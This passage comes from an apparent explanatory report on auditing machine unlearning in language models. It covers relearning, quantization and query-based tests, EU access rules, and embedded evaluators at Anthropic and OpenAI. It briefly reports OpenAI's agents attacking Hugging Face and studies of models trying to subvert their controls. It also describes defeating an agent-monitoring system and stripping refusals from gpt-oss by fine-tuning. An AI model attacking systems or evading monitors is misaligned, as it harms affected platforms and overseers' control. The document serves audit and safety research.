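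The usual controls are also harder to arrange, because the host would have to run the same training on a retain model and on a model whose knowledge is known to be only suppressed, and it may have neither. If the host allows repeated training of the same copy, an auditor could roughly replace the suppressed model by teaching the copy some invented facts, training it to refuse questions about them, and then running the relearning test. If the invented facts do not return, the test is too weak to show anything about the forget set. If they return but the forget set does not, the auditor has some evidence of removal, though recently added facts may be easier to recover than facts from the original training.

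Researchers had the model weights in all the relearning tests described so far, so the results don't measure how often a test through a restricted interface would miss suppressed knowledge.

### Why the final weights cannot prove deletion

So far we have assumed that the auditor has limited access and no reason to think the developer is lying. If the developer might be lying, the auditor cannot prove that the training data excluded a particular record, even with full access to the weights.

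Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that different training data can produce the same weights, or weights too close for a verifier to distinguish. This can happen because each training step averages the changes suggested by a small batch of examples. If two examples would move a weight by 2 and 6, and two others by 3 and 5, both pairs move it by 4. If a model could have arisen with or without someone's record, an auditor cannot tell from the weights whether the record was used.

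A training log does not settle the question either. In a scheme called proof of learning, the developer records the intermediate weights and the data used at each step, and a verifier repeats the steps. The verifier accepts a step if

distance(recorded weights, recomputed weights) ≤ ε

The tolerance ε is necessary because different hardware rounds numbers differently. But it also means that a log can pass the check even if its record of which data the developer used is false. The scheme was meant to catch people who steal a finished model and have no log, whereas a developer asked to unlearn already has the complete log.

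Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable claim a developer can make is that it ran a particular algorithm designed for outside inspection. They suggest verifiable computation, in which the developer supplies a mathematical proof that a program ran as stated. Their argument assumes that a verifier must accept some error at each step, and they leave open how small that error could be in practice. A stricter verifier might catch some false logs.

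The argument limits what an auditor can prove about the past, but leak tests are still useful. If a model reproduces a page from a novel, the publisher has grounds for complaint regardless of what the log contains.

### Audits that expose the retained data

The developer may also distrust the auditor, who has to query the model many times to check a deletion and may learn from the answers whose data is still in the training set. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) proposes checking the privacy of retained records as well as deleted ones, and reports that most existing unlearning methods don't adequately protect the retained records.

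Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026), in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, prove that for some models the auditor cannot avoid learning about retained data. In their setting, a dishonest developer carries out only a share η of the unlearning update, so η = 0 means the model has not changed and η = 1 means the developer has done all the work. The auditor follows the agreed procedure but also tries to work out whether a particular record is in the retain set. Ignoring terms that shrink as the training set grows, the result is

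β ≥ min(κ, 1) × (1 − α − α′)

Here α is the chance of passing a developer who cut corners, α′ is the chance of failing an honest one, and β is the auditor's advantage over guessing about the retained record. The factor κ depends mainly on how similarly the record and the forget set influence the model. If both shift the weights in similar directions, the answer to a question that detects leftover traces of the forget set will also depend on the record.

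If κ is 0.2 and both audit errors are 5%, then β is at least 0.18, so the auditor can guess correctly about 59% of the time instead of 50%. In experiments with logistic regression, a simple classifier, Tang and colleagues found that κ was at least about 0.2 for the most exposed records when the forget set was at most a tenth of the training data, but close to zero for most records. The exposure therefore affects a few people whose data resembles the deleted data, and it shrinks as the forget set grows.

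The proof requires a convex model, for which training has a single best solution, and a particular one-step unlearning method. It also assumes that the answers contain random noise and that the auditor chooses queries without targeting the record. Language models are not convex, so the proof does not cover them. Tang and colleagues found a similar trade-off in small neural networks trained on shopping records and photographs, using up to 30 random queries, but they did not prove it for those networks or test language models.

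The obvious ways to protect retained records during an audit do little. Adding noise to the answers protects the records but makes the audit less accurate, and the auditor can undo both effects by asking more questions. If the auditor could ask only questions that reveal nothing about retained records, someone would have to use those records to choose the questions, and the choice itself would leak information. Tang and colleagues think cryptographic proofs of unlearning are a promising part of a solution, but warn that a dishonest developer can cheat under existing schemes.

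For a public service, the added risk may be smaller than the theorem suggests. If every customer can see the same probabilities as the auditor, the auditor learns nothing about retained records that a determined customer couldn't. The trade-off matters most when the auditor gets more detailed outputs or more queries than the public.

### Building the evidence into the model

A developer could also compare the two models itself and publish the result. *TAPE* (2025) audits unlearning from the difference between the model before and after, without involving the original training. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, go further and train the model to make that difference easy to measure. Their audit score for an answer is the average drop in the log-probability of its tokens:

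G = average of [log p_original(token) − log p_unlearned(token)]

If G is high on the deleted data (the forget set) and near zero on the retained data (the retain set), the developer can show that the update affected the right records. Three of the eleven unlearning methods tested on TOFU did not clearly separate the two sets. Extra training for these three raises G on the forget set to at least 6, which makes each token about 400 times less probable on average, and holds G near zero on the retain set. On Llama 3 8B, this training raised the score for separating the two sets by more than 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1.

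A large gap would also let outsiders spot the deleted records, because the model behaves strangely on them. Tiwary and colleagues therefore have the service draft each answer with the original model and compute G, instead of serving the unlearned model's answers directly. If G is too high, the service rejects the draft and tries again with the rejected words blocked. This sampler made the deleted data harder for outsiders to recognise, and with most unlearning methods the model also kept more of its useful knowledge.

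The auditor has to trust the developer, who holds both models and calculates the score. A high G shows that the forget-set answers became less probable, but suppression also makes them less probable. Because the added training raises the reported score, a good score is weaker evidence than if the developer had not trained for it.

The service still runs the original model, so by Hu, Tian and colleagues' classification this is a decoding-based mask. It may work for a hosted service whose operator keeps the sampler in place, but it cannot protect a model with public weights, because anyone with the original weights can generate answers without the sampler. Releasing only the unlearned weights would expose the gap that the sampler was hiding.

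### Testing a formal guarantee

If an unlearning method comes with a mathematical guarantee, an auditor can test the method instead of searching for leaks in one model. Such guarantees usually use the e^ε limit from differential privacy, so a smaller ε means a closer match with the retain model. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) estimates the smallest ε consistent with what an auditor observes.

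The auditor randomly selects half of several batches of data. The developer's algorithm trains a model on the selected batches and the retain set, then unlearns the selected batches. A guessing procedure without access to the auditor's selection uses the resulting model to guess which batches were in the training data, and may abstain on uncertain cases. The auditor repeats this many times. If unlearning works perfectly, the guesses are right about half the time.

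With only two batches, the conversion from accuracy to ε is simple. A guarantee of ε limits how far each unlearned model can differ from the retain model, so two unlearned models can differ by up to 2ε. The chance of a correct guess is then at most

e^(2ε) / (1 + e^(2ε))

If the guesses are right 99% of the time, ε must be at least about 2.3, before allowing for sampling error. A developer who promised an ε of 1 would have broken that promise. The auditor needs more batches to establish larger bounds, because there are then many more ways to be wrong.

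On CIFAR-100 photographs and Shakespeare's text, methods with formal guarantees produced very small lower bounds, consistent with those guarantees. Methods without guarantees, such as gradient ascent and fine-tuning on the retain set, often produced bounds above 50 or 60. Since e^50 is about 5 × 10^21, a guarantee that weak would allow almost any outcome.

An auditor can refute a guarantee with a high bound but cannot confirm one with a low bound, because a better guesser might have produced a higher one. The main test also covers only guarantees without the small extra allowance δ that many methods include. Although Sarmasarkar and colleagues call their auditor black-box, it needs far more than chat access. It must be able to run training and unlearning repeatedly, and it must know the starting weights and the order of the data. This is feasible for a small model in a laboratory, but for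 a large language model every repetition would require another training run.

The test follows Thudi and colleagues' advice to audit the algorithm, but a developer could submit a sound algorithm for testing and serve a model produced some other way. The auditor therefore also needs evidence that the tested algorithm produced the served weights, and querying the service cannot provide it.

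## What access do external auditors get, and should they get more?

External auditors rarely get enough access to run a stress test on a leading company's model. They should get that access when a developer claims that knowledge is gone from the weights, and they could run the test without taking a copy of the model.

### The case against relying on queries

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) found in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that all publicly known voluntary outside audits of the most advanced models had relied on queries and limited documentation. They argue that this isn't enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter and can miss failures that ordinary test questions don't trigger.

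Two of their other objections apply directly to unlearning. An auditor limited to queries can't examine the parts of a system separately, and so can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter around it. And a developer who knows the test questions can change the answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. This is especially easy with unlearning, because the developer has the forget set and trains the model to stop giving exactly those answers.

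Casper and colleagues want auditors to be able to fine-tune models, because harmful abilities that a developer has tried to remove can return after training on a few examples. They think access to a model's internals is useful even if the public will only use the model through a chat window. A later comparison that Casper co-wrote supports this view, since fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack on nearly every unlearned model.

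They also ask for what they call outside-the-box access, meaning code, training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. Finding good fine-tuning settings can take a developer weeks or months, and sharing them would save an auditor some of that work. They add that an auditor can better judge an attempted fix when given the data used for it and the weights from before and after. In an unlearning audit, these would be the forget set, the original model and the unlearned model.

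Three of the paper's 21 authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and stands to benefit from wider access. But the argument doesn't depend on their word, because anyone with the hardware can repeat the relearning experiments on open models.

### Testing the weights without copying them

If a developer shares a model's weights with auditors, someone could steal or leak them. Casper and colleagues therefore propose "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any process on the model, including fine-tuning, but can't copy its weights.

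An auditor would run a relearning test much as they would through an ordinary fine-tuning service, on a private copy of the model held by the developer. But the auditor would choose the optimizer and learning rate, and could also quantize the model or read its activations.

In one version of this idea, the auditor develops the test with complete access to a mock model and mock data, then submits it to run on the real model. That would catch programming errors, but the auditor would still need several attempts on the real model to find suitable training settings.

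Keeping the weights on the server doesn't rule out leaks. An outsider might be able to reconstruct the parameters from some intermediate results, such as the products of weights and activations, whereas a small subset of the weights would probably be safe to share. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests. They concede that nobody has yet worked out how to build an interface that is both secure and flexible enough for a rigorous audit. A relearning test should be one of the easier cases, because the auditor needs to see only the trained copy's answers.

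Auditors could instead examine the weights in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly sends over 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, to nuclear facilities. Financial auditors work under confidentiality contracts and laws against conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues argue that under such rules, auditors could pose about the same risk of a leak as employees, or less, since competitors regularly try to recruit a company's researchers. But they are unsure whether companies could enforce the rules as firmly on auditors as on employees without legal backing.

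### The case for starting with queries

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that a meaningful audit requires, at minimum, the ability to query the trained model. They reject access to training data, training procedures and the model's architecture as substitutes, because the same data or procedure can produce models that behave differently. By the same reasoning, a record that a developer ran an unlearning procedure can't replace a test of the resulting model.

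Query access has four proposed advantages. It reveals little about the developer's technology or data. Auditors choose their own inputs, so they can test a model before release and in situations that haven't yet occurred. The same test works on different models, even after a developer changes the architecture. Auditors can also easily query an AI system repeatedly, whereas human recruiters audited for discrimination could misreport how they usually decide.

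The third advantage holds for unlearning, because an auditor can put the same questions about a forget set to each new version of a model, while a relearning test may need new settings each time. The fourth, Cen and Alur's claim that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system behaves in practice, is more doubtful. A developer who recognises the auditor's account could give it a different model or a stricter filter, and Cen and Alur list protection against manipulation as a problem for future work.

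Cen and Alur disagree with Casper and colleagues less than it first seems. They say that queries won't be enough for every audit, and they name unlearning audits as a case where the auditor may need to know more about the model. But they doubt that auditors often need access to the entire training pipeline, because a procedure meant for many systems can't be tailored to each one.

Their formal definition helps to show why unlearning is an awkward case. They treat a system f as a rule that assigns a distribution of outputs to each input, and call it compliant if

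g(f) ≤ 0

where g measures by how much the system exceeds some limit. For copyright, g could be the closest match between any output and a protected novel, minus the similarity the law permits. Now take two models that respond identically to every input, although one of them would recite the novel after a few steps of training. Both are the same f, so no choice of g can separate them. A requirement that the novel be gone from the weights can't be expressed this way unless f also covers how the model behaves after someone has altered it.

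### Who has to supply the evidence

Cen and Alur also show that a developer's willingness to grant access depends on whether the auditor presumes compliance or non-compliance. Suppose a regulator allows an unlearned model to answer at most 40% of questions about the forget set after an agreed relearning test. An auditor who presumes compliance fails the model only if the evidence shows that its true score is above 40%. An auditor who presumes non-compliance passes it only if the evidence shows that its true score is below 40%.

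If a model answers 45% of 400 questions correctly, the lower 95% confidence limit is about 41%, so the model fails even under a presumption of compliance. With the same score on 100 questions, the limit falls to about 37% and the model passes. A developer with something to hide therefore benefits from limiting the number of questions an auditor can ask.

Under the opposite presumption, restricting the test hurts the developer. A model that scores 35% on 400 questions passes because its upper limit is about 39%, but with the same score on 100 questions the limit is about 43% and the model fails. The developer therefore has a reason to allow more questions, and would have the same reason to grant access to the weights.

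Cen and Alur's example is a New York City law that requires "statistically significant" bias audits of hiring software without specifying which presumption auditors should use. Any rule on unlearning audits that didn't specify one would have the same gap.

### Trade secrets, cost and reliance on the developer

Cen and Alur warn that the more access auditors have, the closer they come to being able to rebuild the system. This is a good reason not to give them everything, but it is a weaker objection to relearning tests, which require a way to train and query the model but not a full description of how the developer built it.

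They also cite lower cost as a benefit of query access. Computation accounts for little of the cost difference in a final round of stress tests, but Casper and colleagues acknowledge that on-site work adds to it.

Relying on the developer's staff is harder to avoid. Using the developer's code saves time, but a mistake in it or a deliberately low learning rate could weaken a relearning test. The auditor should therefore run the same code on the suppressed control. Comparing the test copy's answers with those of the public service could also reveal whether the developer has supplied a different model.

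Refusing access can do harm too. Casper and colleagues argue that a weak audit can be worse than none because it gives the public and regulators unjustified confidence in a system. They also fear that today's limited audits will set the standard for later rules.

### What European law allows

Casper and colleagues recount that Google, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code. The final law nevertheless mentions source code. Under the current wording of *Article 92*, as given by the European Commission, the Commission may request access to a general-purpose model "through APIs [programming interfaces] or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights, fine-tuning or unlearning.

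The EU's AI Office can use this power to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether a provider complies with the Act if documents have not settled the question. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers who refuse.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, goes much further on access. It covers model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during use. Evaluators may get as much access as the provider's own employees, and providers must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation.

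The regulation's provisions on evaluations don't mention fine-tuning or unlearning. But their list of examples is open-ended, and someone with full access to the weights can normally train a copy, so the Commission could plausibly demand a relearning test. Its decision would have to specify the technical means and conditions, and the access would have to suit the evaluation's purpose. The article on access doesn't say whether evaluators may take the weights away.

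Under another provision, the European Commission may require a provider to disable any logging that could record how evaluators use the model. A developer who can't see the evaluators' training text or learning rate can't easily tune its next model to withstand the same test.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. It has to consider any contracts they had with the provider over at least the previous 12 months, along with any shared ownership or staff. The provider can raise concerns about an expert's independence but doesn't choose the experts.

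Only the Commission can request access, so these powers are of little direct use to a publisher or private person who doubts that a company has unlearned their data. One failed deletion would also hardly amount to a systemic risk at EU level. The Commission could more easily justify an evaluation if a developer relied on unlearning to keep a widely used model from helping someone make a biological weapon.

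Requests to delete personal data fall under the General Data Protection Regulation. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data, or obtaining it through queries, is insignificant given the means someone is reasonably likely to use. For a model with public weights, those means could well include fine-tuning and quantization. The opinion does not give outside auditors any access but, as Cen and Alur point out, national authorities have broad powers to test for compliance.

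### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies can also grant access voluntarily. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in outside evaluators with access like that of its employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Both had started by late November, but on quite different terms.

Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. In 2025, when METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, the non-public evidence consisted of internal documents, written answers and interviews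 with staff.

METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Not knowing the architecture could matter in an unlearning audit, because tests that compare activations layer by layer need at least some of that information. An evaluator might still be able to run a relearning test without it, through Anthropic's own training tools.

Anthropic gives other external evaluators less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. Of the reviews announced so far, this one is closest in subject to unlearning hazardous knowledge. But SecureBio is in the lowest of three access tiers, where investigations are narrow and evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish.

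OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and model checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). The assessors differ in what they can do with these resources.

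Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. The other two assessors are METR and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. The table also draws on the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and on Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

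| Evaluator and company | Subject | Announced access to models |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Roughly that of internal risk assessment teams, without the architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Attempts by models to subvert controls | Selected models and checkpoints, with tools and computing power for independent tests |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples from relevant checkpoints |
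| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Models approved in advance by OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals |

Sampling from an unreleased checkpoint is still black-box testing, because it only collects the model's outputs. Apollo's terms might allow fine-tuning, but the quoted wording leaves this unclear. Goodfire has the most explicit access to internals, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

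Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. OpenAI may also ask for redactions, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

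Critics objected that this isn't the access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but agrees that it falls short of the pledge.

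For an unlearning audit, the right to train a copy of the model would matter more than access to internal messages. Interviews could still help, since staff might know which unlearning method the company used and which tests the model failed.

Short visits can limit auditors as much as restricted access to the systems. When two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, they spent six days at the company over three visits. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Relearning tests might take only hours of computation, but six days could still be too short to set them up, add controls and repeat any that failed.

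Another concern is who pays the evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly fund evaluations by Accenture, a consulting company with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. The European Commission would have to consider such a relationship before appointing Accenture to evaluate Anthropic's models.

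No external auditor appears to have published a completed audit of unlearning in a deployed model. The nearest precedent is a test of OpenAI's internal system for monitoring AI agents, which METR reported in October 2026. One METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the system and found several new vulnerabilities. A company can therefore let outsiders stress-test a safeguard on its own premises and make the results public.

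## Which tests belong at which stage of deployment?

Dorna and colleagues propose that developers guide unlearning with black-box metrics and stress-test the result once, just before deployment. That schedule suits a full relearning test, which needs controls and many training settings, but it doesn't justify skipping all stress testing before then.

### The argument for waiting

Dorna and colleagues conclude that stress tests such as relearning and quantization are best suited to the final audit. They don't count a score taken after these tests as a metric in its own right, because it requires access to the weights, which an auditor may not have. It also takes computation that they compare to training, whereas standard metrics have to run routinely throughout unlearning work.

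Quick routine metrics are clearly needed when there are many models to compare. Dorna and colleagues tuned eight methods with 27 runs each, which gave them 216 models to choose from.

Limited access is a good reason to want metrics that anyone can compute, but it has no bearing on when a developer should run stress tests. The developer has the weights from the start, and an outsider without them can't run a stress test at any stage. Elsewhere in the same paper, Dorna and colleagues call stress tests "usually critical for model-owners in verifying compliance".

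The argument that testing takes too much computation holds only for the full relearning test. By the earlier estimates, 12 relearning runs on every version would multiply the computation for measurement by about 16. A single run on every version would multiply it by 2.3, and a quantization test would only double it. Khan and Sohel want every unlearning paper to report forget-set accuracy at 8 and 4 bits and retain-set accuracy at 4 bits, because these need only a forward pass with rounded weights. They say the same about averaging over at least three training runs, but a developer would have to repeat the unlearning to do that.

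Dorna and colleagues give a better reason to wait when they discuss how to choose between models. They avoid tuning on metrics that need a retain model, since developers rarely have one at that stage, and their relearning test needs one. A developer without a retain model can still give several checkpoints the same short training, on text that doesn't contain the answers, and drop the ones that recover the most. This ranks the checkpoints but can't show that the best one is good enough.

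### Selecting for suppression

The main danger in waiting is that months of tuning may favour models that only hide the knowledge. Tuning on the test data is a mistake in ordinary machine learning, but Dorna and colleagues consider it acceptable in unlearning because the forget set is exactly what the developer wants to erase. However, each round can also reward a model for avoiding the tested answers, so after enough rounds a good score is weak evidence of removal.

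The experiment by Che and colleagues shows how this can turn out. They picked each method's best checkpoint by a black-box score:

score = [(A − A′) − (U − U′)] / (A − 0.25)

A and A′ are accuracy on hazardous biology questions before and after unlearning, U and U′ are general usefulness before and after, and 0.25 is the accuracy expected from guessing. A model would score 1 if its accuracy on those questions fell to 0.25 and it lost no usefulness.

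Representation rerouting scored 0.96, ELM 0.95 and RMU 0.84. Yet the strongest attack on the weights or activations recovered the least knowledge from RMU, with an accuracy of 0.57, compared with 0.66 for rerouting and 0.71 for ELM. A developer who left stress tests until the end would have taken the rerouted model to the final audit, where it would have failed.

Even with earlier tests, the developer might not have produced a model that passed. Only TAR withstood the tests, and its model could barely write fluent text. But the developer would have learned sooner that tuning the other methods further was unlikely to help.

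Frequent stress tests can create the same problem, because the selected checkpoint may resist only the settings used to choose it. The developer should therefore hold back some training texts, optimizers and questions for the final audit. Avoiding this problem is a stronger reason for a separate final audit than saving computation.

### Two tests in a row

This example uses invented numbers to show what each stage contributes. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models, and unlearning has removed the knowledge from 30 of them. A black-box metric passes 95% of those 30 and 40% of the other 70. A relearning test then passes 90% of the models without the knowledge and 10% of the models that still have it.

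| Stage | Knowledge removed | Knowledge suppressed | Share with knowledge removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Pass the metric | 28.5 | 28 | 50% |
| Pass the metric and the relearning test | 25.7 | 2.8 | 90% |

On average, 56 or 57 models pass the metric, and about half of them still have the knowledge. Passing both tests raises the chance of real removal to about 90%. However, the two tests together also reject four or five of the 30 models whose knowledge was really removed.

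If the developer skipped the metric and ran the relearning test on all 100 candidates, 27 good models and 7 bad ones would pass, so removal would have succeeded in 79% of the models that passed. Running the metric first therefore makes a final pass more reliable and avoids more than 40 relearning tests.

A developer who takes one model to the final audit, picked at random from those that passed the metric, has about an even chance of failing. With five models, the chance that at least one passes is about 97% if they fail independently, but five versions made with the same method may well fail together.

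The result also depends heavily on how many candidates had actually lost the knowledge. If only 5 of the 100 had, 11% of the candidates that passed the metric would have lost it, compared with 53% of those that passed both tests. A figure as low as 5 may be realistic, given how much knowledge Deeb and Roger recovered after every unlearning method they tested.

The example assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, so a suppressed model has a 10% chance of passing the relearning test whether or not it passed the metric. Suppose instead that the 7 suppressed models that pass the relearning test are all among the 28 that passed the metric. Then about 26 good models and 7 bad ones pass both tests, and a pass means removal only 79% of the time, no better than with the relearning test alone. If all 7 had failed the metric, every model that passed both tests would be good.

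Shared errors are the more likely problem, because auditors often score the relearning test with the same metric and questions they used at the first stage. A metric that misses a reworded answer before relearning can miss it afterwards too. Using a different metric and new questions at the second stage makes the two tests less likely to share errors.

### Matching the test to the release

The right stress tests also depend on what outsiders will be able to do with the model. Che and colleagues give two reasons to tamper with a model during an evaluation. If outsiders can alter the model, because its weights are public or leaked or its host offers fine-tuning, tampering reproduces a real threat. For any other model, tampering adds a safety margin against prompt attacks that nobody has found yet. They borrow the idea of a safety margin from engineering, where buildings have to withstand several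 times the expected load.

| Form of release | Tests that reproduce a real condition | Tests that only add a safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, without fine-tuning | Prompts and black-box metrics on the service as it runs | Relearning; quantization below the served precision |
| Hosted, with fine-tuning | Relearning through the customer's interface | Relearning with settings that customers can't choose; quantization below the served precision |
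| Served at low precision | Quantization in the format served | Relearning, unless users can train the model; still lower precision |
| Open weights | Relearning, quantization and pruning | Training beyond the means of any plausible attacker |

When a model is hosted without fine-tuning access, customers can't change its weights, so a failed relearning test doesn't show that they can extract anything. If the developer promises only that users can't get the forgotten material, the failure is a reason to run more prompt tests. But if the developer has told someone that their data is no longer in the weights, the failure refutes that claim, regardless of who has access to them. The failure would also matter in practice if the weights were stolen, because the thief could fine-tune the model as the test does.

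Nobody knows how many steps of fine-tuning correspond to a good prompt attack, so an auditor can't state a safety margin the way an engineer states a building's, as a multiple of the expected load. Che and colleagues offer some guidance on which kind of fine-tuning comes closer to a prompt attack. Three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation in how well their 11 attacks worked, and the largest separated fine-tuning on biology papers from all the other attacks. Fine-tuning on harmless text gave results that resembled those of prompt attacks made without gradients, so it is a closer stand-in for a prompt attack on a hosted model than fine-tuning on biology papers.

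When a developer hosts a model and lets customers fine-tune it, a relearning test reproduces something those customers do every day. Some may try to recover the unlearned knowledge, but others could recover it by accident, since training on harmless text is sometimes enough. The developer should run the test through the customers' interface, with the same file checks, adapter sizes and range of learning rates, and question the fine-tuned model with the service's filters on. A second test without those limits shows how much the protection depends on them, which matters if the company later relaxes them.

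When a model is served at low precision, the audit should test the quantized version. Khan and Sohel describe a regulator who audits a model at 16 bits while the public service runs it at 4. They also point to healthcare and legal products that run on the user's own device, where they consider 4-bit storage mandatory.

The tested format also has to match the deployed one, since Khan and Sohel's simulated and real 4-bit results disagreed. A developer who tests a format that nobody will use could reject a good model or accept a bad one.

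A check of general ability can't replace this test. In the simulation, GradDiff's retain-set accuracy rose from 0.510 to 0.538 at 4 bits, so the quantized model looked as useful as before even though some of the forgotten answers had returned.

**Open weights.** Anyone can train, quantize or prune a downloaded model, so all three tests reproduce real conditions. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra says that developers can no longer enforce safety controls once they release a model's weights. Her team found that removing the safeguards from several open-weight models was trivial and cheap. She adds that tamper-resistant safeguards would be ideal, but that it is unclear if anyone will ever achieve them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also notes that open-weight models largely lack the safeguards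 a host adds around a model.

### Fine-tuning tests before open releases

Developers have not always tested open-weight models against tampering. Che and colleagues note that Meta's published safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 reportedly did not include any tampering, although Meta released the weights of both.

Before releasing the gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI ran such a test to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them. It was not an unlearning audit, because OpenAI had not tried to remove knowledge from a finished model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, data on dangerous subjects and perhaps more than a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

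They first used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired answers, to make gpt-oss-120b comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to answer expert questions using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges.

One biology test asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, but after the training it beat the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. Testing only the released model would have missed this ability.

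The cybersecurity training improved scores only slightly, within the margin of error. The original model had never refused those tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gain to removing refusals and to the browser, neither of which helped much with hacking.

The altered model beat o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, by one point on only one of four internal biology tests. It did not beat o3 on any of the cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that the altered model had not reached the "High" danger threshold in either field. The results contributed to the decision to release the unaltered model.

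An unlearning audit could assume the same attacker as Wallace and colleagues but not use the same training data. They trained on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions and let the model search the web, which makes sense for measuring the most an attacker could achieve. In an unlearning audit, though, a correct answer could then come from the new training or a web page rather than from knowledge that survived unlearning.

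Passing a full set of relearning runs on an 8-billion-parameter model would be weak evidence that the model could resist an attacker with a million dollars, because the earlier estimate for those runs was under $80. But with a million dollars of training, even a model that never had the knowledge could learn it. For a hazardous open-weight model, it is more useful to measure how much extra training an attacker needs because of the unlearning.

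OpenAI had also reduced the amount of biology in gpt-oss's original training, roughly halving several datasets. To see if this had helped, Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had no such reduction. After the same training to stop them refusing requests, the two performed similarly on biology, so the reduction seems to have had little effect. The comparison is rough because the models differed in other ways. Wallace and colleagues also warn that further training on the documents OpenAI filtered out might produce larger gains than their method did.

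One study of general ability tested a near-final checkpoint instead of the released version, which was reasonable because the two were about equally capable. Doing the same in an unlearning audit would be riskier, because even a short round of ordinary training after the audit could restore the unlearned knowledge. The developer should at least repeat the metrics and a short relearning test on the exact files it will publish.

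*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how the developers of another open-weight model test tampered versions of it before release. They run manual safety tests on every release candidate. For misuse such as weapons development, they also test "abliterated" versions, which have had their refusals removed, to check that dangerous abilities are absent whether or not the model refuses. The results and a recommendation from the head of safety and security inform the decision to release. A cybersecurity company and two Swiss government bodies also get early access to the candidates.

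Testing every candidate keeps the release from depending on a single model. But removing refusals wouldn't be enough to test an unlearned model. After RMU, for example, a model could still fail to answer once its refusals are removed, then recover the knowledge with a little training.

Meta's Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, shows why open-weight developers also need quantization tests. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), Meta used 4-bit quantization and other methods to cut the model's memory needs from about 55 gigabytes to under 20. Meta checked the model's usefulness and found "minimal to no degradation on agentic tasks". NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* page lists a full-precision version and two roughly 4-bit versions for consumer hardware. It describes safety tests covering content, agents' behaviour, information flows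 and catastrophic risk, and recommends further tests for each application. A developer that claimed to have unlearned something from a model released this way would need to test all three versions.

### Updates and later deletion requests

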